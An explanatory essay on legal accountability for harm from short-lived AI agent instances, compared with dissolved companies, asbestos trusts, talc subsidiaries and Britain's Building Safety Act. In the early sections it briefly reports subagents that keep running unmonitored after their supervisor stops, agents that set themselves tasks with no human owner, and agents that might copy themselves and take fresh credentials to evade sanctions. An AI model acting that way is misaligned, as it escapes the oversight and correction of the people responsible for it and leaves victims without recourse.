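# Accountability for harms caused by short-lived AI agent instances

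## What ends when an agent instance ends

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task in several steps, with an AI model choosing each step based on the results so far. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process documents and move data between systems. Many agents run for only minutes or hours. A program starts one for a task, collects the result and shuts it down. Harm from the task may appear months or years later. Accountability for that harm means that a person or company must answer for it, which in private law mostly means paying the victim.

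Courts and legislatures have long dealt with the similar problem of companies that closed before their victims appeared. The comparison is partly apt, but where it fails depends on what an agent consists of and which parts of it stop.

### Models, instances and subagents

The model is the trained part of an agent, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input text into an output text. The company that trains it is the developer. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and feeds the outcome back as new input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls this software the "harness". The agent plans, acts and observes the outcome, then repeats these steps until it finishes.

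An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context, meaning the text of its task plus whatever it has read and produced so far. A hundred instances of one model can run at once for different customers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a context window (the text a model can work on at one time) together with the user who opened it, or roughly one chat session. This definition fits less well now that agents start other agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 agents on one task. How many separate agents such a group contains is disputed.

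An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and starts other agents, called subagents. The deployer is the person or company that puts the agent to work in its business or service. The user is whoever gives the agent its task, if that is someone other than the deployer. Lawyers also use the term "principal" for a person on whose behalf another acts.

According to *Create custom subagents*, from Anthropic's manual for the programming agent Claude Code, every call to a subagent creates a new instance with a fresh context. The subagent works from a message in which the orchestrator describes the task and from some standing instructions, without the earlier conversation. It can run on a different model from the orchestrator's and can start subagents of its own, down to five levels. When it finishes, it returns a summary, while the files it read and the steps it took stay in its own context.

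Engineers deliberately keep some of the data a subagent handles out of the orchestrator's context. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that this is a subagent's real value. It also makes errors harder to investigate later, because the orchestrator may report a job as complete without ever having held the data that contained the error.

How long a subagent lasts depends on the design. Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, sorts current practice into four patterns. In the two simplest, the subagent exists for a single task, and most uses follow the simplest pattern. In the more elaborate patterns, the orchestrator keeps its subagents running, sends them further messages and ends them with a "kill" command. Shutdown can fail. Reid and colleagues describe subagents that keep running unmonitored after their supervising agent has stopped. They propose a stop signal that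 passes down the chain and a time limit on every instance.

### What stays behind

Shutting down an instance stops one process but doesn't change the model. Developers may keep old models for a long time; Arbel and colleagues mention that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models. But a new instance of a preserved model starts without the earlier instance's context, so its explanation of that instance's mistake is a guess. An investigator could instead repeat the task with the same input, but the same prompt can lead to different behaviour on different trials, so a second run without the mistake proves little about the first. Gabison and Xian (2025) list this instability among the known weaknesses of agents in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*.

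An instance's log is the stored record of what it received, did and produced. Claude Code can use the log to resume most finished subagents where they stopped, with their full history of actions and results. A shutdown is therefore often reversible until the log is deleted, which Claude Code does after 30 days by default.

An agent instance's credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to enter other systems, can also outlast it. They help an investigator if the company issued them to that instance alone, but often it didn't. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work through an account that several principals share or that belongs to no particular principal. In those cases, an investigator can trace actions only as far as the account.

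An agent instance's effects on the world remain after it ends. An agent with permission to change data can alter records or delete a database. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners fear agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them. The paper adds that write access makes this fear worse, because nobody may be able to roll back the harm.

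### Termination and dissolution

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, owe debts and be sued by people it injures. Dissolution legally ends the company, which can then act or be sued only as far as the law still allows. Before dissolving, it normally pays the creditors it knows of and distributes what is left to its owners. The owners have limited liability, which means they can lose at most what they put into the company. A person whose injury appears after the dissolution may therefore have no defendant to sue, and the money may now belong to people whom the law shields from the company's debts.

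An agent instance never has property or legal obligations of its own. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on English law and new technology, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so an AI system cannot itself be responsible for harm, though people and businesses that use it can be. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) contrasts subagents with company subsidiaries. A company must register any subsidiary it sets up, and the subsidiary then has a legal identity and directors. An agent can create further agents with no registration and no record of the authority under which each one acts, and the person responsible may not know that they exist. Blycha, Myint and colleagues are promoting a registry of their own design, which gives them a reason to overstate this difference, but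 they and the Taskforce agree that an agent has no legal personality.

Anyone who could be sued while an instance was running (the deployer, the developer, perhaps the user) can still be sued after it shuts down. However, evidence may be lost, along with the chance to correct the error easily. While a subagent is working on a set of records, the old and new versions are both available and can be compared in minutes. Later, the old system may be gone as well as the subagent.

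Deterrence also works differently for companies and agent instances. A company that expects to be in business next year has a reason to avoid damages. Reid and colleagues hold that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, whose identities are transient. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that an agent under sanction could copy itself and take fresh credentials, and compares this to a "phoenix company", a new firm that carries on the business of an old one and leaves the debts behind. Arbel and colleagues disagree in part. They think that capable agents do respond to costs and rewards, provided that the law can attach these to something lasting. A 40-minute instance does not last long enough to meet that condition.

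Making AI systems legal persons is under discussion. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Law Commission of England and Wales on the danger of "liability gaps", in which no person is liable for harm from an AI system. Personhood would let a victim sue the AI system, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that the victim could collect nothing from an AI defendant without assets unless the law also required something like insurance.

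### Tracing, paying and suing in time

A victim can get compensation only if someone can trace the act to a person or company, that person or company can pay, and there is still time to sue. A rule that ensures one of these conditions may leave the others unmet.

In much of the technical literature, accountability means tracing. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. Tracing requires connecting the harm to an instance and the instance to a person, and either step can fail. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that lets an agent speed up its internet connection. Three months later the FBI calls about intrusions into a defence contractor's network, but the small agents that had probed the routers were "spun down months ago". Even if a log survives, it may be incomplete. In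 an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent passes a task to another, which fetches sensitive data from an outside service. The log records the second agent's request but not that the first agent began the task.

Identifying the agent at fault can be difficult even with complete logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 2025 test in which Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, had experts mark where each failure began, and checked whether automated methods could find the same point. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 percent. Better models have probably raised those figures since. But the test supplied the logs, which a claimant who comes years later may not have. How much this matters depends on whom the victim wants to sue. The victim need not identify the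 subagent at fault to sue a company that ran all the agents, but must do so to sue the developer of one of several models involved.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls an injurer judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Automation makes it easier to become judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies that offer automated legal help to thousands of users at low cost, with assets that might not cover even a fraction of the damage from one systematic error. Drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, the paper argues that such a company has no financial reason to care about liability beyond what it owns. It therefore takes fewer precautions, and its victims recover less money after an accident.

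Time matters because some harm is latent, meaning that it appears long after the act that caused it. Every legal system sets a limitation period, the time allowed for suing, which often runs from the day the victim discovered the harm or should have. Many systems add a longstop (a "statute of repose" in American law), a final cut-off that usually runs from the act or the sale, whether or not anyone has discovered the harm. If the limitation period is three years from discovery and the longstop is ten years from the act, a victim who discovers the harm after five years has three years to sue. One who discovers it after nine years has one year, and one who discovers it after eleven can no longer sue.

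What the victim must prove depends on the kind of claim. In negligence, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Strict liability requires no proof of a lack of care. For a product, it is broadly enough to show that a defect caused the damage. Gabison and Xian, writing about American law, explain that harm from services usually leads to a negligence claim and harm from products to strict liability, that software has features of both, and that agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous. In a chain of agents, they write, a principal who picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection, but once that agent picks further agents, negligent supervision is the better claim against the principal. For either claim, the victim needs evidence of what the principal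 did and checked at the time, and old company files disappear just as logs do.

### The clinic example

In an invented case, a company forms for a single contract, to move a clinic's patient records from one system to another. It uses an orchestrator, which starts twelve subagents running on models from two developers. One subagent runs for 40 minutes and drops the drug-allergy field from the records of 300 patients. The company routinely deletes its logs after six months. After a year it dissolves, and its last $50,000 goes to its owner. Three years after the migration, one of the 300 patients receives the wrong drug and suffers a $2 million loss.

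The company deployed the agents and was also the principal they worked for. The clinic was its customer. The company no longer exists, so the patient might consider suing the owner, the two developers or the clinic. The owner has limited liability and received only enough money to cover 2.5 percent of the loss. The developers may well be able to pay, but only one of their models produced the error, and the logs that would have shown which one are gone. The clinic is easy to find, but it may argue that it hired a specialist and relied on the result.

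Shutting down the subagent after 40 minutes did the patient little damage in itself, because for six months anyone with access to the logs could still have found the mistake and restored the allergy field. Once the logs were deleted, that was no longer possible. The dissolution six months later removed the most obvious defendant before the patient had an injury to sue for. If a three-year limitation period runs from the migration, it is expiring as the patient falls ill, but if it runs from discovery, it has only just begun. The records of the other 299 patients may still lack the allergy field, though this has so far harmed nobody.

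## A dissolved company with unspent insurance: the Krafft-Murphy case

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that builders once used widely for insulation and fireproofing. People who breathe it in may fall ill decades later, often after the company that exposed them has closed. Krafft-Murphy, a plastering business in the Washington area, was one such company. A 2013 ruling in its case settled whether victims could still sue a dissolved Delaware company whose only remaining assets were old insurance policies.

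*In the Matter of Krafft-Murphy Company, Inc* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2013), which lawyers usually cite as Anderson v. Krafft-Murphy, concerned a plastering company formed in 1952 that also supplied and installed a sprayed asbestos product. From 1989, people with asbestos-related injuries named the company in hundreds of lawsuits. It stopped work in 1991 and dissolved in 1999, without notifying its creditors or setting anything aside for later claims. By then its only assets were the liability policies it had bought from several insurers while it was in business. These policies required the insurers to defend the company in court and pay the damages it owed, and the claims so far had not used up the coverage.

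For years after the company dissolved, its insurers kept defending and settling cases in its name. In 2010 the company began asking courts to dismiss the suits filed more than ten years after it dissolved, arguing that nobody could sue a company that had been dissolved for more than three years. The claimants then asked Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's company law, to appoint a receiver, a person who takes charge of a company's remaining affairs under the court's authority. A receiver could answer the lawsuits if the company could no longer act for itself.

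### Closing a company under Delaware law

Under older judge-made law, dissolution was a company's "civil death". Pending lawsuits ended and nobody could start a new one. Sections 278 to 282 of Delaware's corporation law replace that rule.

Under section 278, a dissolved company continues to exist for three years so that it can sue, defend lawsuits, pay its debts and distribute what is left. It may not carry on its old business. The Court of Chancery can extend the three years, and a suit that starts within them continues until it is finished.

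Section 279 allows the court to appoint a receiver "at any time" at the request of a creditor, a shareholder, a director or anyone else who shows good cause. The receiver collects the company's property and can sue and defend suits in its name. However, the receiver must have something to do, which in practice usually means that the company has property it never distributed.

A dissolved company can settle with its creditors with or without a court. Section 280 describes the court-supervised route. The company mails a notice to every known claimant and publishes it in newspapers. The notice sets a deadline for claims at least 60 days away. Richards Layton (2020), a Delaware law firm, compares this deadline to the bar date in a bankruptcy, by which creditors must file their claims. A claimant who receives the notice and misses the deadline loses the claim. If the company rejects a claim, the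 claimant has 120 days to sue.

Future victims cannot answer a notice, because they don't yet know they are victims. The company must therefore ask the court how much security (money or a guarantee) to provide for them. Based on the facts the company knows, the security must cover claims that are likely to arise or come to light within five years of the dissolution, a period the court can extend to up to ten years. The court can also appoint a guardian, at the company's expense, to represent the unknown claimants.

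A company that wants to avoid court can follow section 281(b). Within three years it must adopt its own plan, which must make reasonable provision for known claims and for unknown claims likely to appear within ten years. Nobody has to approve the plan in advance. Under either procedure, shareholders receive whatever remains. If the assets fall short, the company pays the same percentage of each claim of equal rank.

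Section 282 limits what a late claimant can recover from a shareholder after a proper distribution. The shareholder owes either their proportionate share of the claim or the amount they received, whichever is smaller. Someone who held 10 percent of the shares and received $50,000 would owe $20,000 on a claim of $200,000, and $50,000 on a claim of $2 million. If the company took the court-supervised route, its shareholders owe nothing on suits that begin after the three years. Shareholders of a company that made its own plan have weaker protection. As Fox Rothschild's *Potential Limitation of Stockholder Liability* explains, a claimant can still argue that the plan was unreasonable and that the proportionate-share limit therefore doesn't apply. Even then, no shareholder has to return more than they received.

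Krafft-Murphy had taken neither route.

### How the two courts ruled

In *In re Krafft-Murphy Company* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered whether the dissolved company's insurance policies still had any value. Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder owes damages, so if nobody could still hold Krafft-Murphy liable, the policies were worthless and a receiver would have no property to manage. The longest period in the dissolution rules was ten years, and Vice Chancellor Parsons found no evidence that the legislature had meant liability to last beyond it. He noted that Delaware, unlike California and New Jersey, does not let a dissolved company continue indefinitely. He therefore refused to appoint a receiver for suits filed after the ten years, and he thought one unnecessary for earlier suits because the insurers had promised to keep defending them.

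The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in November 2013. It held that a right that depends on a future event is property as long as the event can still happen, as it had held in 1952 for rights in land. The company's insurance policies were therefore property if someone could still win a judgment against it.

The judges decided that a victim could still sue the company after the ten years had passed. In their reading, the ten years set only how far ahead a closing company must plan to protect its directors and shareholders. The history of the statute supported them. A 1990 version had required companies to provide for claims until the "applicable statutes of limitation" expired. This gave directors no date to plan by for slow-developing injuries, so in 1994 the legislature substituted the five- and ten-year periods. If it had wanted to bar later claims, it could have said so, as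 it did for claimants who ignore a notice or fail to sue after a rejection.

The court also rejected the insurers' promise to keep defending the earlier suits. After three years the company had lost its power to act, and its insurers could not restore that power, so only a receiver could lawfully defend any suit that began after that.

The ruling gave the claimants someone to sue, but they still had to prove their cases, and the ordinary limitation periods still applied. Such a ruling also helps only where a dissolved company has undistributed assets. A Delaware court remarked in 1980 that section 279 offers "little solace" to a late claimant once a company has distributed everything.

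The value of an old policy can also depend on where the company was incorporated. Illinois bars claims brought more than five years after dissolution. In 2012, the Ohio Supreme Court applied the Illinois rule to a dissolved company called Sager and held that its insurance had no value once nobody could sue it. A Delaware company with the same policies would still have been worth suing.

### Occurrence and claims-made policies

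The insurers had agreed to pay damages "because of bodily injury caused by an occurrence", so these were occurrence policies, which cover harm that happened while the policy ran, even if the victim claims much later. If a worker breathed in asbestos in 1975 and sued in 2005, the company could claim on its 1975 policy, although it had paid the last premium decades before. A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while it runs. A company that closes stops renewing its insurance, so claims-made cover ends with the business unless the company buys an extension for late claims. If Krafft-Murphy had bought claims-made policies, it would probably have had no money to pay its victims.

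An occurrence policy usually covers an injury only if it happens during the policy period, and a careless act in that period is not enough. This limit is easy to miss in asbestos cases. Many American courts have held that asbestos injures the body from exposure onwards, long before a doctor can diagnose anything, so at least part of the injury falls in the years when the company was insured. Other latent harm may not affect the victim until the day of an accident. If an occurrence policy has ended by then, it may not cover the injury either.

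### Other cut-offs, and the argument for an end date

Many American states follow the *Model Business Corporation Act (2016 Revision)*, written by a committee of the American Bar Association. Under the Act, a dissolved company may publish a notice, either once in a local newspaper or for 30 days on its own website. Anyone who has not sued within three years of publication loses the claim, including people whose injuries have not yet happened. This deadline applies only if the company publishes the notice. The *New Hampshire Business Corporation Act* (2013) also sets a three-year deadline. The Vermont Legislature's version allows five years and lists insurance among the assets that claimants can reach.

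In Britain, a court can restore a dissolved company to the official register so that someone can sue it. Under section 1030 of the *Companies Act 2006*, applicants normally have six years from the dissolution to apply, but they can apply at any time to bring a personal injury claim. The court must refuse if the claim itself would be out of time, though it can order that the years between dissolution and restoration don't count towards the limitation period. Restoration doesn't bring back money that the owners have spent, so it is most useful when the company was insured. Since 2016, claimants have often been able to sue a dissolved company's insurer directly without restoring the company first.

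The official comment on the Model Act describes its three-year cut-off as "arbitrary" but a "reasonable compromise". Without a time limit on suits, a company could never finish closing, its directors could not work out how much to hold back for creditors, and its shareholders could not safely spend what they received.

Shareholders worry about having to return money years after a company dissolves, as the Panex case shows. *The Integrity of Delaware's Corporate Dissolution Statute* (Pivin, 2011) describes how Panex dissolved in 1985 and paid about $9.9 million to the bank Goldman Sachs, a passive investor with 13 percent of the shares. In 1992 the Virgin Islands sued Panex over pollution, and it eventually won a $51.6 million judgment against the trust that had taken over the company's affairs. In 2006 the Virgin Islands tried to recover the $9.9 million from the bank. The Court of Chancery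 refused, holding under the older version of the statute that the legislature had decided three years was long enough. The court also feared that an unlimited duty to return money would discourage people from investing in companies.

The argument against a short cut-off is that it excludes a large share of the victims. Pivin cites insurance statistics from 1985 on general liability claims, which include claims over defective products. Insurers had heard of only 30 percent of the expected claims three years after the policy year, 60 percent after eight years, and 75 percent after thirteen. The figures are old and count from the policy year rather than from a company's dissolution, but they show how many claims can arrive after a company closes. A short cut-off therefore gives companies a reason to close early to avoid paying, which Pivin calls the "dissolution incentive".

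Krafft-Murphy suggests a stronger reply to the argument for finality, which is that owners' liability can end without the insurers' liability ending too. No claimant in the case was pursuing a shareholder or a director, and the company had already paid for its cover, so the insurers were the ones who would have gained from a ten-year cut-off. They might answer that old claims are hard to defend once witnesses have died and files are lost. That is true, but limitation periods exist to deal with that problem whether or not the defendant has dissolved. The argument for finality is much harder to dismiss when the company has no insurance, because any payment on a late claim has to come from former owners who may have done nothing wrong.

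Owners may also sell the business before they close the company. A firm that buys only the assets normally leaves the debts with the seller. Delaware courts make exceptions when letting the buyer escape would be unjust, a doctrine called successor liability. Pivin lists four situations in which it may arise:

- the buyer agreed by contract to take on the liabilities;
- the sale was in effect a merger;
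- the buyer is the old company continuing under a new name;
- the sale was a fraud.

The third doctrine could apply to a phoenix company. Pivin wants Delaware courts to use it against companies that sell all their assets so that nothing is left when they dissolve. It applies only to firms that took over the business, whereas Britain now also allows orders against associated companies in cases of defective buildings.

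### Bankruptcy and people who are not yet ill

A company facing more asbestos claims than it can pay has a different problem from Krafft-Murphy's. If it pays victims in full as they sue, the money runs out and those who fall ill later get nothing. Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims it expected. In bankruptcy, creditors normally file claims and vote on a plan. People who didn't know they would become ill could do neither, so the court appointed a legal representative to negotiate for them.

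The resulting plan set up the Manville trust, which began work in 1988. The trust received cash, insurance money and a large holding of the company's shares. In return, a court order sent all asbestos claims to the trust instead of the reorganised company, an early example of channelling. In 1994 Congress wrote this arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, which applies only to asbestos. A court can protect the company from future claims if it appoints a representative for future claimants and at least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote approve the plan. The trust must also be able to treat similar present and future claims in substantially the same way.

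Equal treatment has meant small payments. The Manville trust at first paid claims in full, but by 1990 it had almost run out of cash. It resumed regular payments in 1995 at 10 percent of each claim's assessed value. In 2001 it halved this to 5 percent, so someone with a $200,000 claim received $10,000. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2011 that asbestos trusts were paying between 1.1 and 100 percent of a claim's value, with a median of 25 percent.

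These percentages depend on forecasts of how many people will fall ill. If the forecast is too low, early claimants get too much and later ones too little, as happened in the Manville trust's first years. The future claimants' representative is supposed to press for caution, but critics doubt that every representative is independent enough to do so, since the bankrupt company often proposes the candidate. Still, future victims have a representative before the money is paid out, which a Delaware company that makes its own plan under section 281(b) doesn't have to give them.

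### Johnson & Johnson's talc subsidiaries

Johnson & Johnson faced tens of thousands of lawsuits claiming that its talc products, including baby powder, had caused cancer, which it denies. The company was wealthy and did not need bankruptcy itself. In 2021 it used a Texas law that lets a company split in two. It placed the talc liabilities in a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which then filed for bankruptcy. A successful plan would have settled present and future claims together while the parent company carried on as before.

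A federal appeals court ended the first attempt in January 2023. It held that bankruptcy is for companies in financial distress, and that LTL was not in distress because it could call on its parent for about $61.5 billion. LTL filed again that April, and a bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case in July for a similar reason. The third attempt used another subsidiary, Red River Talc, and offered about $9 billion. A judge in Texas rejected it in 2025, finding faults in how lawyers had collected claimants' votes and that the plan protected other companies too broadly. Johnson & Johnson did not appeal.

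In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson turned to an ordinary settlement, proposing to pay $5.5 billion to resolve the remaining ovarian cancer claims over its talc. The deal takes effect only if at least 95 percent of the claimants join (Chapman, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement*). There are about 76,000 lawsuits (Revell, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson agrees to pay $5.5B to settle talc lawsuits*), so the average payment would be roughly $72,000 per lawsuit before lawyers' fees. The first payment, of up to $3 billion, is due in 2027. The total could rise with the number of people who take part (Knauth, 2026, *J&J reaches sweeping talc deal that could end decade of litigation*).

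The claimants were in a weak negotiating position because a federal judge had ordered them a week earlier to show why their cases should continue, after their expert witnesses failed to link the company's product directly to the cancers. That may partly explain why the offer is smaller than the $9 billion of 2025, although the earlier plan was also meant to cover people who had not yet fallen ill. An ordinary settlement cannot bind people who have no claim yet and never agreed to it. They can still sue Johnson & Johnson later, when it will still be solvent, whereas the three bankruptcy plans would have prevented such suits.

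These rulings don't stop a business from putting risky work into a small company from the start. The courts objected to a subsidiary using bankruptcy when it could draw on a rich parent's money. A small company that never had a claim on its parent's money could well be in real financial distress when the lawsuits arrive.

### The clinic example

If the company that moved the clinic's records was a Delaware corporation, the injured patient can still sue it without a receiver. It dissolved two years before the injury, which leaves one of the three years Delaware allows for suits. But the company has no assets, and the owner would have to return at most the $50,000. Insurance might not add to that. Software companies often buy claims-made cover for their errors, and that would have ended with the business. An occurrence policy that lapsed at the dissolution would probably not cover the injury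 either, because the missing allergy field hurt nobody until two years later. Under the Model Act, the patient also has a year left if the company published its notice when it dissolved. In Britain, the patient could apply to restore the company at any time, as long as the time limit for the claim itself had not passed. A company with $50,000 left would have been unlikely to choose the court-supervised route, but that route might have prevented the injury, because a guardian for future claimants could have asked someone to check the migrated records before the owner took the money.

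## Building companies set up for one project: Britain's Building Safety Act

Johnson & Johnson created its talc subsidiaries after it had been sued, but British property developers usually set up a separate company for each block of flats before building it. That company sells the flats, passes on the profit and closes. In 2022, after a fire in London showed how dangerous many of these blocks were, Parliament gave courts and tribunals the power to make other companies in the same group pay.

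### Why property developers use special purpose vehicles

A special purpose vehicle is a company that exists to hold one asset or carry out one project. To build a block of flats, the vehicle buys the land, borrows from a bank and from its parent company, hires a contractor and sells the flats. Developers use these vehicles for ordinary commercial reasons. The bank can take the whole project as security without competing with the group's other lenders, and outside investors can invest in a single building. If the project fails, limited liability protects the rest of the group.

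A company set up for one building project has little left to do after it sells the last flat. Its corporate group then typically winds it up and moves any remaining assets elsewhere in the business, according to vLex's *Building Safety Act*. Anyone who later sues the company has almost no chance of recovering money.

In June 2017 a fire spread through the cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Inspectors then found dangerous cladding and other fire defects in many more blocks. People who buy a flat in England normally buy a long lease. A landlord owns the building and recovers repair costs from the leaseholders through a service charge. Many leaseholders therefore faced large bills for defects they had not caused and could not have seen.

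They had little hope of recovering the cost from whoever had built the block. Under the Defective Premises Act 1972, anyone who takes on work to provide a home must make sure it is fit to live in, and later buyers can rely on this duty. But as RIBA's *New liability period for buildings comes into force on 28 June* (2022) notes, claims expired after six years. That period began when the work was completed, so claims over a block finished in 2005 expired in 2011, six years before the fire. A leaseholder in a newer block might still be in time to claim, but often only against a project company with no assets.

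### Piercing the corporate veil

English courts rarely pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding the separation between a company and its owners and making the owners pay the company's debts. In Adams v Cape Industries (1990), another asbestos case, the Court of Appeal accepted that a group may use a subsidiary so that liability for future business falls on that subsidiary alone. In Prest v Petrodel Resources (2013), the leading judgment in the Supreme Court confined piercing to cases where someone already has a legal obligation and deliberately evades it by using a company they control. A property developer that sets up a company before buying the land owes nothing yet to the future leaseholders, so it has no obligation to evade.

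American courts are somewhat more willing to pierce the veil, but they also require more than a company without assets. The best-known example is Walkovszky v. Carlton, which New York's highest court decided in 1966. A taxi had run over and severely injured Walkovszky. The company that owned it had two cabs and carried $10,000 of insurance, the legal minimum. Walkovszky alleged that Carlton held shares in ten such companies and ran them all as one business.

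The majority held that this might justify making the whole group of companies pay, but didn't make Carlton personally liable. For that, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton was doing business as an individual, for example by moving personal funds in and out of the companies. The majority added that if $10,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that owners who deliberately leave a company too poor to meet the claims its business is bound to cause should be personally liable for them. Walkovszky later amended the complaint to allege that Carlton ran the business personally, and the courts let the case continue.

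The British reform follows the majority's distinction. It makes related companies pay for a vehicle's dangerous buildings and leaves individual shareholders alone.

### Building liability orders

Under section 130 of the *Building Safety Act 2022*, the High Court can order that one company's liability for a building is also the liability of an associated company. The power covers liability under the Defective Premises Act and any liability resulting from a risk to people's safety from fire or structural failure. The claimant must still establish that the first company is liable.

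Two companies are associated if one controls the other or if a third company controls both. A company controls another if it holds at least half of the shares or votes, or has a right to at least half of the income or of the assets on winding up. It also has control if it has the power, directly or indirectly, to have the other's affairs run as it wishes. The association need only have existed at some time between the start of the building work and the date of the order, so a court can still make an order against a parent that sells its project company the day after completion.

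The court can make an order about a dissolved company, even if it dissolved before the Act came into force. The money comes from a related company that still exists, whereas Krafft-Murphy's victims in Delaware depended on the dissolved company's unspent insurance. A claimant who doesn't know which companies are related can apply for an information order, which requires the liable company to disclose them.

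The court must also consider the order "just and equitable", which the Act leaves undefined. *381 Southwark Park Road RTM Company Ltd v Click St Andrews Ltd* (Jefford, 2024) was an early test of this requirement. According to HKA's *381 Southwark Park Road RTM Company Ltd v Click St Andrews Ltd*, a project company called Click St Andrews agreed in 2020 to add three prefabricated penthouses to a building of fourteen flats. In July 2021, after the original roof had been removed, water poured in. The trial also revealed inadequate fire protection and beams too weak for the upper storey. By then Click St Andrews was in liquidation, so the leaseholders asked for an order against Click Group Holdings, which owned it through another company.

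Mrs Justice Jefford granted the order. The vehicle had existed only to buy the freehold, develop the top floor and sell. It was "inevitably thinly capitalised" and depended on loans from the group. The same man directed both companies, and the holding company had guaranteed the vehicle's performance of the contract.

The leaseholders may have gained little from winning. The order covered only the fire and structural defects, but their individual losses came largely, if not entirely, from the water, which was unrelated to any risk of fire or collapse. There was also considerable doubt whether the holding company had any real assets. The judge accepted that the order might be of limited value, but held that a respondent's wealth should seldom decide whether an order is fair.

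The High Court went further in Crest Nicholson v Ardmore (2026), holding that a court can make a building liability order before anyone has established the original company's liability. The Court of Appeal gave permission to appeal in June. Mills & Reeve's *Building Safety* (2026) reports that companies in the Ardmore group have since gone into administration, a form of insolvency, or applied for temporary protection from creditors. It is unclear whether the appeal will go ahead. A building liability order can spread a debt across a group, but it cannot help much if the whole group is insolvent.

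### Remediation contribution orders

Section 124 of the Act provides a separate remedy for the cost of repairs. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears property disputes, can order a company or partnership to contribute to that cost if the tribunal considers this just and equitable. Leaseholders, landlords, local authorities and the government can all apply. The building must contain at least two homes and be at least 11 metres or five storeys high. In most cases, the work that caused the defect must have finished in the 30 years before 28 June 2022.

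The applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a legal duty. The tribunal can order payment from a landlord of the building, its property developer or an associate of either. Unlike the rules for building liability orders, the definition of an associate here includes companies that shared a director at any time in the five years before 14 February 2022. Control counts only if it existed on that date.

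Triathlon Homes v Stratford Village Development Partnership concerned five blocks in the former athletes' village for the 2012 London Olympics. Mondaq's *Triathlon Homes LLP v Stratford Village Development Partnership & Anr* reports that repairing their outer walls cost more than £24.5 million and that Triathlon, a social housing provider with flats in the blocks, sought an order for about £18 million of this. The original property developer's finances were precarious. Its owner, Get Living, was wealthy but had acquired it only in 2018, after the blocks were built.

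The tribunal made the order against both in January 2024, although a public fund had already agreed to pay for the main works. In a passage Jefford later relied on, it explained that Parliament wanted to stop a wealthy parent from "hiding behind the separate personality of the development company". The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2025. The UK Supreme Court's case summary, *Stratford Village Development Partnership and another v Triathlon Homes LLP and another*, shows that the judges refused to reopen what is just and equitable. They agreed to consider only whether an order can cover costs from before June 2022, and listed a hearing for November 2026.

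An order over Vista Tower, a 16-storey block in Stevenage, covered many more companies. The developer, Edgewater, sold the tower to an investor, Grey, in 2018, and the defects came to light afterwards. BCLP's *Building Safety Act* (2026) reports that Grey sought an order against Edgewater and 95 companies that it said were associated through shared directors. The tribunal made about 75 companies jointly and severally liable for roughly £13.3 million, so Grey can collect the whole sum from any one of them.

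The companies appealed. They argued that the Act refers to "a specified body corporate" in the singular, so the tribunal should have made separate orders for separate amounts (Croskell, 2026, *Remediation Contribution Order Upheld by Upper Tribunal*). They also argued that Grey had to show that each company took part in the development or benefited from it. The Upper Tribunal rejected both arguments in January 2026. Mills & Reeve report that the Court of Appeal is due to hear a further appeal by 8 March 2027, so the order could still be overturned.

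In November 2026 a tribunal ordered repayment of £46.5 million that the government had spent on seven Manchester buildings developed by Urban Splash (Hodgson, 2026, *Tribunal rules Urban Splash companies liable for £46.5m remediation costs*). The tribunal made orders against five of the eleven respondents the government had named. One investment fund avoided an order because it made its own decisions and the company alleged to control it could not dictate them. A related entity counted as an associate through a shared director, but the tribunal thought an order against it would be unfair because it had no meaningful connection with the buildings and outside investors had an interest in its money. This account comes from *Judgment handed down in one of 'The Lawyer's Top 20 Cases'* (Bailey, 2026), published by the chambers of a barrister who acted for both the fund and the related entity.

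### Reopening claims that had expired

A remediation contribution order doesn't depend on an earlier claim, but a building liability order only passes on a liability that a company already has. A building liability order would have done little for older buildings if claims against the original company had stayed out of time. Section 135 therefore lengthened the limitation period under the Defective Premises Act. The period is now 15 years for claims that arise after 28 June 2022 and 30 years for earlier claims over new homes. The law treats the 30-year period as always having applied, so a claim over a block finished in 2000, which had expired in 2006, can now be brought until 2030. Both periods run from completion of the work, whether or not anyone has found the defect.

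One objection to the longer period is that people had planned around the old deadline. A contractor who finished a block in 2000 could reasonably throw away the drawings in 2010. Weightmans' *Limitation under the Defective Premises Act is now up to 30 years* warns that firms may lack the evidence to defend such claims. They may also lack insurance, because building professionals commonly buy claims-made policies and may have let them lapse. The longer period also applies to small architects' practices that never used a special purpose vehicle.

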